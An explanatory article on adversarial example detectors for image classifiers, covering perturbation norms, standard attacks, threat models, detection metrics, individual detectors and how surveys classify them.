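# How adversarial example detectors are surveyed and compared, and why their reported detection rates disagree

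## What is an adversarial example detector, and how is it scored?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model mislabel it. An adversarial example detector is a procedure that labels each input to the model as clean or adversarial, so that the system can reject the adversarial ones before acting on them. The protected model is called the victim classifier, and in nearly all of this research it is a neural network that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) tabulates more than thirty detectors, and new ones still appear, including *Learning to Verify* (2026).

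Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognized as a panda and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, which on that network's input scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled it a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) recounts.

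### The definition, and how to measure a small change

Let f be a classifier, x an image that f correctly labels y, d a measure of distance between images, and ε a positive number. Following Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, a valid image x′ is an adversarial example for f at x if

f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

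The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

The distance is a substitute for human perception, which is hard to model. Researchers usually measure it with one of a family of norms. Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels, with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker changes them to 0.23, 0.50, 0.66 and 0.90. The differences are 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0, and each of the four common norms gives a different size for this change.

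| Norm | What it measures | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels altered | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| L2 | ordinary Euclidean distance | √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.04 |

A budget can be interpreted only if its norm is known. The same altered image can be within an L2 budget of 0.05 but exceed an L∞ budget of 0.03. The gap between the norms widens with the size of the image. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three color channels, for a total of 3,072 values. If every value shifts by 8/255, or about 0.031, the L∞ distance is 0.031, the L2 distance is 1.74, and the L1 distance is about 96.

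Comparing perturbation sizes also requires knowing the pixel scale. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measures distances on pixel values from 0 to 1, whereas *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 in one paper and ε = 0.031 in another can be the same perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the norms matches human vision perfectly.

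### Detecting is a different task from classifying robustly

It has proved hard to build the obvious defense, a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on adversarial examples generated during training, but their best CIFAR-10 network classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) observed that no defense had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, and that researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting them instead.

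Rejecting adversarial inputs is useful in itself. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the examples of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects an adversarial input and an online service that traces a client who repeatedly sends them.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) defines robustness with and without a detector. A classifier is robust on an image x if it correctly labels x and every x′ within ε of it. A classifier that can also reject inputs is robust with detection on x if it labels the clean x correctly and, for every x′ within ε, either rejects x′ or labels it correctly. Without the requirement to label the clean image correctly, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that pass this test.

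Tramèr disputes what he says most researchers have assumed, that detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly. Detection seems easier because the system doesn't have to recover the right label, but the definition still covers *every* allowed perturbation. Most detector papers lead with a detection rate, which measures performance only on the adversarial examples that the experimenters generated.

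### The attacks that recur

Researchers generate adversarial examples with a fairly small set of published algorithms, and they still use the old ones. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tests on FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool, four attacks published between 2014 and 2016.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

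x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and θ is the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and FGSM moves every value by ε in that direction. Small steps are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output changes by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

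BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, takes many smaller FGSM steps and clips the image after each one to keep it within ε of the original. PGD, or projected gradient descent, does the same but usually starts from a random point within that limit, often with several restarts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, found that the runs ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

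Three further attacks look for a small change instead of spending a fixed budget:

- CW, from Carlini and Wagner, minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that shrinks as the target class overtakes its rivals. It comes in L0, L2 and L∞ versions. A confidence setting, κ, makes the attack continue until the wrong label wins by a chosen margin.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as if it were linear near the image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes. It keeps the L2 distance small.
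- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, ranks pixels by how much each would raise the score of the target class and changes the top few, possibly by a lot. It is an L0 attack.

All of these attacks need the network's gradients. *Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), needs only the network's output scores. It searches randomly for a wrong label by trying square-shaped changes at random positions. *HopSkipJumpAttack*, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels, uses binary search to reach the boundary where the label flips, and tests small random nudges there to estimate which way to go next.

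AutoAttack combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with FAB, another gradient-based attack, and Square Attack, and it has no settings for the user to tune. Croce and Hein built it after finding that PGD can fail when its step size or loss is badly chosen, which makes a weak defense look strong. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published robust classifiers and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. These classifiers had no detectors, but a weak attack can also make a detector look better than it is.

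### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker knows

Attackers differ in their access to the victim classifier. In a white-box attack, they have full access, including to the weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Chen and colleagues divide these attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the probability of each class, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the label. In a gray-box attack, as Aldahdooh and colleagues use the term, the attacker knows the training data but not the model. The attacker trains a substitute, attacks it with full access, and then tries the resulting examples on the victim. These examples often fool the victim too, a property known as transferability. Chen and colleagues, however, count such transfer attacks as black-box.

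Knowledge of the detector is a separate matter. Carlini and Wagner, in their 2017 paper, distinguish three levels:

- A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge adversary knows which kind of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge adversary has the detector's parameters as well and can design an attack to fool classifier and detector together. Researchers call an attack designed in this way adaptive.

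The two scales are easy to confuse because "white-box" can refer to either. When Aldahdooh and colleagues report white-box results, the attacker has full access to the classifier but doesn't know the detector exists. Carlini and Wagner use "white-box" for an attacker with full access to both. A detector that catches 95% of white-box attacks in the first sense may catch far fewer in the second.

### From a score to a detection rate

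Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Feature squeezing, a simple example from Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on the image and on "squeezed" copies that have fewer color levels or some blurring. The score is how much the predictions differ, and the detector flags the image as adversarial if the score is above the threshold.

Imagine a detector with scores between 0 and 1, tested on 100 clean and 100 adversarial images.

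| Detector's score | Clean images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1 | 70 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 25 | 3 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 55 | 2 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags 70 + 20 = 90 of the 100 adversarial images, so its detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is 90%. It wrongly flags 1 + 4 = 5 of the 100 clean images, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. The 100 adversarial images should all be ones that the classifier mislabels. None of the attacks that Kurakin and colleagues describe guarantees a wrong label, and Aldahdooh and colleagues exclude failed attacks because an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly does no harm.

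Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images, so a detection rate is nearly useless without its FPR. At 0.4, the detection rate rises to 95% and the FPR to 20%. The tradeoff can be far worse for real detectors. Carlini and Wagner found that two early detectors tested on CIFAR-10 had an FPR of 40% at a detection rate of 70%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR as the threshold varies. The area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here an adversarial image, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For the invented table, this is 0.96, counting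 ties as half. The paper also offers a rough scale, which it calls debatable, that rates values above 0.9 as excellent and values between 0.6 and 0.7 as poor.

Another common summary is the FPR at 95% detection, which is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the adversarial ones. In the table, it is 20%. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) reports it alongside the AUROC.

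The label "FPR at 95% true positive rate" can also mislead, because its meaning depends on which class is called positive. In the neighboring field of out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal images as the positive class. The metric is then the share of abnormal inputs the system accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. Under this convention, the same invented detector would score 10% instead of 20%, but its AUROC would not change.

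Xu and colleagues reported that feature squeezing detected 85% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of around 5%. Granese and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10, but with their own attacks and their own rule for counting a detection, and found an average AUROC of 0.664 and an FPR of 73.6% at 95% detection. Such disagreement is not unusual, and someone who reads only one of the two papers will think the detector's performance is more settled than it is.

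## What do detectors measure to tell an adversarial input from a clean one?

Detectors measure irregularities in an image's pixels, or in the activations or probabilities that the victim classifier computes from the image. They have no clean original to compare it with. The classifier is a neural network that processes the image in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The last layer gives every class a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

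Photographs of dogs fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and many detectors are based on picturing that part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reason that moving along the surface changes what a picture shows, so a perturbation that leaves the content alone must push the image off the surface. They assume this and don't claim to prove it.

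### Distance from the training data

The detector of Feinman and colleagues, KD+BU, combines kernel density (KD) with Bayesian uncertainty (BU). Kernel density measures how closely an input is surrounded by training images of the class that the classifier predicts for it. Let φ(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer for an input x, and let t be the predicted class. The density is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the training images xᵢ of class t.

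Each training image adds to the density a number near 1 if its activations almost match the input's and near 0 if they are far away. If an attacker makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, but the activations stay far from those of real dogs, the density is low. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as far. A value that is too small leaves gaps in the density between training points, and one that is too large blurs the differences. The right value depends on the data. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) chose 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 3.79 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

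Feinman and colleagues tracked a few digit images through the steps of a BIM attack. The kernel density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. A detector based on kernel density should therefore miss an adversarial example that ends up very close to training images of the wrong class.

Bayesian uncertainty is meant to help there. It relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but this detector leaves it on, runs the same input T = 50 times, and measures how much the predictions vary:

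U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ ŷₜ‖²,

where ŷₜ is the list of class probabilities from run t. Suppose there are two classes. If every run gives (0.9, 0.1), then U = 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. If half the runs give (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), then U = 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Inputs near the boundary between two classes tend to have high uncertainty, because small changes to the network can flip their label.

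This measure works poorly on inputs far beyond the boundary. Feinman and colleagues tested a version of BIM that keeps running long after the label has changed. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the resulting images had a higher uncertainty than their clean originals, compared with at least 74.7% for the other attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that switching off half the units no longer changes the prediction for such images. Density still worked, since almost 99% of the same images had a lower density than their originals. An image that is close to the wrong class's training data and far from the boundary is hard to detect with either measure.

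Either measure can be used alone with a threshold. To combine them, Feinman and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The threshold then applies to that probability. Fitting the model requires adversarial examples, which they generated with four attacks. They also trained the detector to accept clean images with added random noise, about as large as the adversarial perturbations, so that it would not flag every disturbed image. The survey *Adversarial Examples* objects that the method works only on networks with dropout, which sharply limits its use.

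### The arrangement of the neighbors

Density can fail to distinguish an adversarial example from a clean input even when the adversarial example is not especially close to the wrong class. Ma and colleagues constructed a clean point and an adversarial point with 50 neighbors each. The two points had the same kernel density and the same average distance to their nearest neighbors, but their neighbors were arranged differently.

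Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes this arrangement by how fast the number of neighbors grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the length of a line segment, quadruples the area of a disc and multiplies the volume of a ball by eight. If doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbors by 2ᵐ, the data around the point have roughly m dimensions. In the constructed case, the estimated LID was about 1.5 for the clean point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

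The estimate needs only the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₖ from the input to its k nearest neighbors:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹.

Here is the calculation for two invented inputs with four neighbors each.

| | Distances to neighbors | ln(rᵢ / r₄) | Mean | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | −1.39, −0.69, −0.29, 0 | −0.59 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | −0.36, −0.22, −0.11, 0 | −0.17 | 5.8 |

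The adversarial input's neighbors are all almost equally far from it, as is typical in spaces with many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Multiplying every distance by ten would leave the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) unchanged, so LID, unlike kernel density, does not measure how far away the training data are.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change every pixel, so it can move an image in far more directions than the manifold has. An image just off the manifold probably has neighbors from several classes, which together spread over more dimensions than neighbors from one class would.

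The detector compares the input with a random batch of 100 clean training images, using k = 20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It computes one LID estimate from each layer's activations, combines the estimates into a probability with logistic regression, and applies a threshold to that probability. As with KD+BU, the training data include clean, noisy and adversarial images. Estimates from such small batches are unstable, but Ma and colleagues argue that training the logistic regression more than compensates for this. They present LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples rather than as a finished defense.

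Earlier work on detection with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) left the confidence of the attack to future work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested it in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Detection generally became worse when they raised κ, the confidence setting of the CW attack, even if they retrained the detector on examples with the same κ. Training on a mixture of confidence levels did not help either. A possible explanation is that a high-confidence example lies deep inside the wrong class, where its neighbors mostly belong to that one class and their dimensionality is again low. Lu and colleagues also found LID weak against images made for another network and against EAD, which extends CW with a penalty on the L1 distance.

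### Distance from the class averages

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares an input with a statistical summary of each class, whereas KD and LID compare it with individual training images. Lee and colleagues assume that the activations of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with a different center for each class but the same shape. If this were true, the class probabilities would take exactly the form that softmax produces. But a softmax classifier's activations need not be Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that they might be. As evidence, they report that assigning images to the nearest cloud classified them about as accurately as softmax did.

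Let f(x) be the activations for an input, μ_c the average activations of class c in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary around their class averages. The score is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, so low scores are suspicious. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much variation is normal in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input one unit from the class average scores −1 if the difference is in the first activation, but −100 if it is in the second.

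Lee and colleagues add two refinements. Before scoring an input, they move every pixel value slightly in the direction that *raises* the score, which is an FGSM step used in reverse. They found that this can widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. They also compute a score Mₗ for each of several layers and add up the scores with weights αₗ:

final score = Σ αₗ Mₗ(x).

The averages and the covariance matrix come from clean training images alone. The weights come from a logistic regression, which Lee and colleagues fitted on both clean and adversarial images in their experiments on adversarial examples. The threshold applies to the regression's output.

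Because M(x) uses the nearest class, an input scores well if its activations lie near *any* class average, even that of a class the picture doesn't show. The detector will therefore probably miss attacks that imitate the activations of a clean image from another class. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe one such attack, the feature adversary attack, which works on the network's intermediate layers instead of its final output.

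### Statistics of the pixels

A detector can avoid this problem by ignoring the activations. Researchers who study image quality have found that natural photographs share statistical regularities, known as natural scene statistics (NSS), which manipulation disturbs. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, the NSS detector of Kherchouche and colleagues is based on the assumption that adversarial perturbations also disturb these statistics.

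The detector first normalizes the image by subtracting the local average from each pixel and dividing by the local contrast, which leaves mostly fine texture. It then fits two families of bell-shaped curves to the distribution of the normalized values. One is symmetric with an adjustable shape, and the other can have a different spread on each side. The parameters of the best-fitting curves go into a binary classifier trained on clean images and on adversarial images from PGD, and the threshold applies to the classifier's output.

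Since these measurements summarize the whole image, they should barely change when an attack alters only a few pixels. Aldahdooh and colleagues list an attack that alters just one, and another that slightly rotates or shifts the picture, which should leave its texture mostly unchanged. False alarms are also likely, because the measurements contain no information about the victim classifier and so can't separate a perturbation that changes the label from harmless noise or ordinary photo editing.

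### Predictions before and after squeezing

KD+BU, LID, Mahalanobis and NSS all train on adversarial examples, so they may fit the particular attacks used in training. Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing needs only clean images. It relies on the hypothesis that adversarial perturbations are fragile. Simplifying an adversarial image slightly should remove the perturbation and change the classifier's prediction, while the prediction for a clean image should stay much the same.

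Xu and colleagues use three kinds of squeezer:

- Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer color levels. To reduce a pixel value between 0 and 1 to i bits, it multiplies the value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again. With 4 bits, a pixel that an attacker has raised from 0.60 to 0.63 returns to 0.60.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it.
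- Non-local smoothing finds similar patches across a larger area of the image and averages them.

Let g(x) be the list of class probabilities for x. The score for one squeezer is the L1 distance between the predictions before and after squeezing:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁.

If the probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8, 0), the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Scores range from 0 to 2, reaching 2 when the classifier gives one class a probability of 1 before squeezing and a different class a probability of 1 after. With several squeezers, the detector takes the highest score, since nobody knows in advance which squeezer works best against the attack. The drawback, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a clean image gets its score from whichever squeezer damages it most.

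Feature Squeezing sets its threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images score above it. For the best combinations of squeezers, the threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.14 on CIFAR-10, so a threshold from one dataset can be useless on another. One reason for the difference is that squeezing degrades color photographs much more than MNIST's handwritten digits. A 2 × 2 median filter lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3% but hardly affected it on MNIST.

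Each squeezer removes some perturbations better than others. Reducing the bit depth removes small changes spread over many pixels, but can't undo the large changes to a few pixels that L0 attacks make. Median smoothing removes these large changes well because they resemble isolated black and white specks, which photographers have long used it to clean up.

Feature squeezing should miss a perturbation strong enough to survive squeezing, because the classifier then makes the same mistake on the original and squeezed images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) observes that the Carlini/Wagner (CW) attack is vulnerable to squeezing partly because it changes the image as little as possible. A cruder attack that makes larger changes could be harder to detect, which would reverse the usual ranking of attacks.

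### Reconstruction error

MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed independently at about the same time, replaces the fixed squeezers with a trained one. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learns only from clean images, so it should rebuild them well and rebuild adversarial images less well. If A(x) is the rebuilt image, the reconstruction error is the distance

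E(x) = ‖x − A(x)‖,

and the detector flags inputs whose error exceeds a threshold.

A reconstruction detector should miss very small perturbations, because the autoencoder makes errors on clean images too. Suppose the autoencoder is off by 0.02 on each of the 3,072 values in a clean CIFAR-10 image, for an L2 error of 1.11. The CW attack in Xu and colleagues' experiments needed an average L2 perturbation of only about 0.29. Even if the autoencoder removed the whole perturbation, and its own errors were unrelated to it, the error would rise only to √(1.11² + 0.29²) ≈ 1.15. The error could easily vary by more than this increase between clean images.

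MagNet therefore also runs the classifier on both the input and the rebuilt image and measures how much the predictions differ. This is nearly the same idea as feature squeezing. A tiny perturbation can change the prediction a great deal, so this test can catch examples that the reconstruction error test misses, but only if the autoencoder removes the perturbation. Aldahdooh and colleagues caution that denoisers may leave some of the noise or add distortions of their own, and that they are not effective on L0 attacks, whose few altered pixels may survive.

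### Rejection by another classifier

MagNet changes the input and then consults the same classifier. Deep neural rejection (DNR), from Sotgiu and colleagues, leaves the input alone and has additional classifiers judge its activations. As Aldahdooh and colleagues explain, it takes the activations of the last few layers and trains a support vector machine (SVM) on each. An SVM is a classifier that places a boundary between the classes, and the ones used here judge similarity with a bell-shaped function of distance, much as kernel density does. Another SVM combines their outputs into one final score for each class. DNR rejects the input if the highest of these scores is below a threshold, that is, if

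max over c of s_c(x) < θ.

The hypothesis is that an adversarial example does not convincingly resemble any class when several layers are considered together. Training does not require adversarial examples.

SFAD, short for selective and feature-based adversarial detection, comes from Aldahdooh and colleagues themselves, so their survey is not a disinterested source on it. It processes the activations of the last layers with blocks that compress them, resample them or add noise, and trains new classifiers on the results. It then combines three tests:

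- whether an uncertainty score derived from clean training data passes a threshold
- whether the new classifiers' highest softmax probability passes another threshold
- whether the new classifiers agree with the victim classifier about the label

Both methods should catch examples that barely cross a decision boundary and miss those that strongly resemble the wrong class in the layers they use. In their own tests, Xu and colleagues adjusted the attacks to produce high-confidence examples where they could, because a system could easily reject low-confidence ones. SFAD's agreement test adds some protection, but not if the new classifiers make the same mistake as the victim model, which is a real risk because they work from its activations.

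### Paths through the network

Network invariant checking (NIC) also uses activations, but focuses on how they change from layer to layer. It assumes that clean images activate a network in regular ways, and that an adversarial image must break this pattern somewhere to reach the wrong label. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, NIC monitors the size of the activations within a layer and how the set of active units in one layer leads to the set in the next, which its designers call provenance.

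For each layer, NIC trains one-class classifiers, which fit a boundary around clean data without examples of attacks. A joint classifier then combines their outputs. The position of the joint classifier's boundary is the threshold, and the detector flags any input that falls outside it.

An older detector, SafetyNet, also relies on activation patterns, but it is trained on adversarial examples. It rounds the activations of a late layer to a discrete code and gives the code to an SVM. *Adversarial Examples* notes that the rounding forces an attacker to solve a discrete optimization problem, where gradients are less useful.

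NIC would probably miss a perturbation that keeps the activations within their normal range and order in every layer. Such a perturbation is harder to make than one that imitates the wrong class in a single layer, but it works on the same principle. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, regard this as a weakness of all methods that examine activations, since attackers can craft inputs that cause harmful behavior while imitating normal activation patterns.

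### What recent detectors add

Some recent detectors keep an old signal and measure it more carefully. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* uses the Mahalanobis distance, an idea it credits to Lee and colleagues, but replaces their single shared covariance matrix with one for each class. It also guards against corrupted training data in two ways. One version searches for the most compact subset of samples and computes the average and covariance from those alone, while another excludes individual activations instead of whole samples. These changes should describe clean data better, but an image whose activations fall near the average of the wrong class will still look normal.

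*KoALA*, by contrast, has no threshold on a final score. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, represent each class by a prototype, the average of its activations, and classify an input by finding the nearest prototype. They do this with two different measures of distance and flag the input if the resulting labels disagree. If p is the input's list of activations, scaled to be positive and to add up to 1, and c is a prototype, the two distances are

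KL(c‖p) = Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ / pᵢ)

and

L0(c, p) = the number of positions i where |cᵢ − pᵢ| > τ · (average of |cⱼ − pⱼ| over all positions j).

KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is meant to respond to small changes across many activations. L0 distance, which here counts activations rather than pixels, is meant to respond to large changes in a few. The setting τ, between 0 and 1, determines which differences count. In this made-up example, τ = 1 and there are two classes, A and B.

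| | Activations | KL distance from input | L0 distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.04, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | | |
| Prototype A | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Prototype B | 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.11 | 2 |

The input is closer to B by KL divergence but closer to A by L0 distance. Because the two labels differ, KoALA flags the input and returns no class.

Like feature squeezing and MagNet, Li and Shoukry's detector compares two predictions, and like Mahalanobis detectors, it measures the distance to class averages. It adds a choice of two distances that should be hard to fool together, and a proof that under certain conditions they can't be. The proof assumes that the total change in the activations is limited, that no single activation changes by more than 3/16 of its original value, that both distances give the right label for the clean image, and that the prototypes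 of the true and the wrong class differ enough in at least one position. Under these assumptions, no perturbation can make both distances favor the wrong class.

The proof also suggests that KoALA could miss larger changes in the activations and confusions between classes with similar prototypes. The proof's limit applies to activations, but attackers change pixels. A small change in the pixels can produce a large change in the activations unless the network limits this effect, so keeping the pixel changes small does not by itself satisfy the proof's conditions. Adding KoALA to an existing classifier also requires replacing the final layer and training the other layers further, though only on clean images.

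Functional attribution is a larger departure, because it uses neither the activations nor changes to the image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measure whether an input depends on the network's weights in the same way as trusted examples do. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of trusted images that the network is known to handle normally.
2. Generate many slightly different versions of the network by sampling weights near the trained ones.
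3. For each version, compute the loss on every trusted image and on the test input. The true label of the test input is unknown, so the original network's prediction takes its place.
4. Calculate how strongly the loss on the test input correlates with the loss on each trusted image. For image classifiers, average the correlations within each class and take the highest average.

The detector flags an input if the result is below a threshold, because a low result means that no class of trusted images explains the prediction well. Functional attribution somewhat resembles Bayesian uncertainty estimation, which also alters the network and repeats the prediction. But Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the prediction for one input varies, while functional attribution measures whether the input's loss varies together with the losses on trusted images. A confidently wrong prediction that hardly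 varies under dropout could still have a loss that correlates unusually with those losses.

Functional attribution was designed mainly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a network and that a particular trigger sets off. The paper calls its evidence on adversarial examples preliminary, and its theoretical argument also fits backdoors better. A backdoor has to leave performance on clean inputs intact, so it should depend on weights that matter little for those inputs, which would explain the low correlation between the losses on triggered and clean inputs. An ordinary adversarial example exploits a network that nobody has tampered with, and it may depend on the same weights that the network uses to recognize clean images of the wrong class. If so, functional attribution should miss it, because its loss would rise and fall with the loss on those images.

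## How do the surveys classify detectors, and what do they compare?

Surveys classify detectors by when they act, what technique they use, whether they change the victim classifier, and whether they learn from adversarial examples. These criteria are separate, so a detector's group depends on the survey. Most surveys compare detectors using only published results or ratings, but Aldahdooh and colleagues also ran new experiments.

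### From surveys of defenses to groups of detectors

The early surveys covered attacks and defenses together and gave detection little space. Akhtar and Mian's 2018 review sorts defenses by whether they change the data, change the model or add another network. Aldahdooh and colleagues call it the first review in the field, but the order is unclear because *Adversarial Examples* was already public in December 2017. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) count two earlier surveys of the field, and *Adversarial Examples* is not one of them.

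Researchers who built or attacked detectors needed finer groups and drew them up sooner. In the feature squeezing paper, Xu and colleagues distinguish detectors that use sample statistics, detectors trained on adversarial examples, and detectors that look for inconsistent predictions. Carlini and Wagner, also in 2017, sorted the ten detectors they attacked into four groups:

- three use a second neural network
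- three use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most
- two use other statistical tests
- two randomize the network or blur the input

Aldahdooh and colleagues credit *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) with the first classification of detectors. It groups them by whether they use auxiliary models, statistics or prediction consistency. Xu, Evans and Qi had already used nearly the same three groups in a paper about a particular detector, so the credit is right only if groupings in such papers don't count.

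### Reactive and proactive defenses

*Adversarial Examples* divides defenses into reactive ones, which deal with adversarial examples after engineers have built the network, and proactive ones, which make the network more robust beforehand. The reactive defenses are detection, input reconstruction and network verification, which checks whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance. The proactive ones are training on adversarial examples, more robust architectures and distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities.

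The division is useful to someone who has a finished classifier and can't retrain it. It doesn't help anyone choose between detectors, because they are all reactive. Some methods also don't fit neatly into one category. Reverse cross-entropy, a method from Pang and colleagues, retrains the classifier so that clean images of each class lie closer together in its last layers, and then applies a kernel density threshold. The survey counts it as reactive, although much of the method is carried out during training. MagNet has detectors and an autoencoder that repairs the inputs they let through, so the survey lists it under detection, reconstruction and combined defenses.

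Serban and colleagues define "reactive" and "proactive" differently. In their usage, a reactive defender responds to known attacks, while a proactive one tries to anticipate new ones. They argue that most defenses in the literature could be called reactive, since they address a known threat, small perturbations measured in a stated norm. They therefore drop the distinction. Training on adversarial examples is proactive in the older sense but would usually be reactive in theirs.

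### Guards and defenses by design

Serban and colleagues instead divide defenses into guards, which are placed around the classifier and leave it unchanged, and defenses by design, which change its architecture, training data or loss function. A guard can be a detector, which discards suspicious inputs, or an input transformation, which is meant to weaken the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier.

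With this scheme, an engineer can tell whether a defense can be added to an existing model and what happens when it raises an alarm. Serban and colleagues point out that a cloud storage service can refuse to classify a picture, but an autonomous vehicle may not be able to ignore a traffic sign. Input transformations avoid refusals, but they can lower the classifier's accuracy, for example when they compress a high-resolution medical image.

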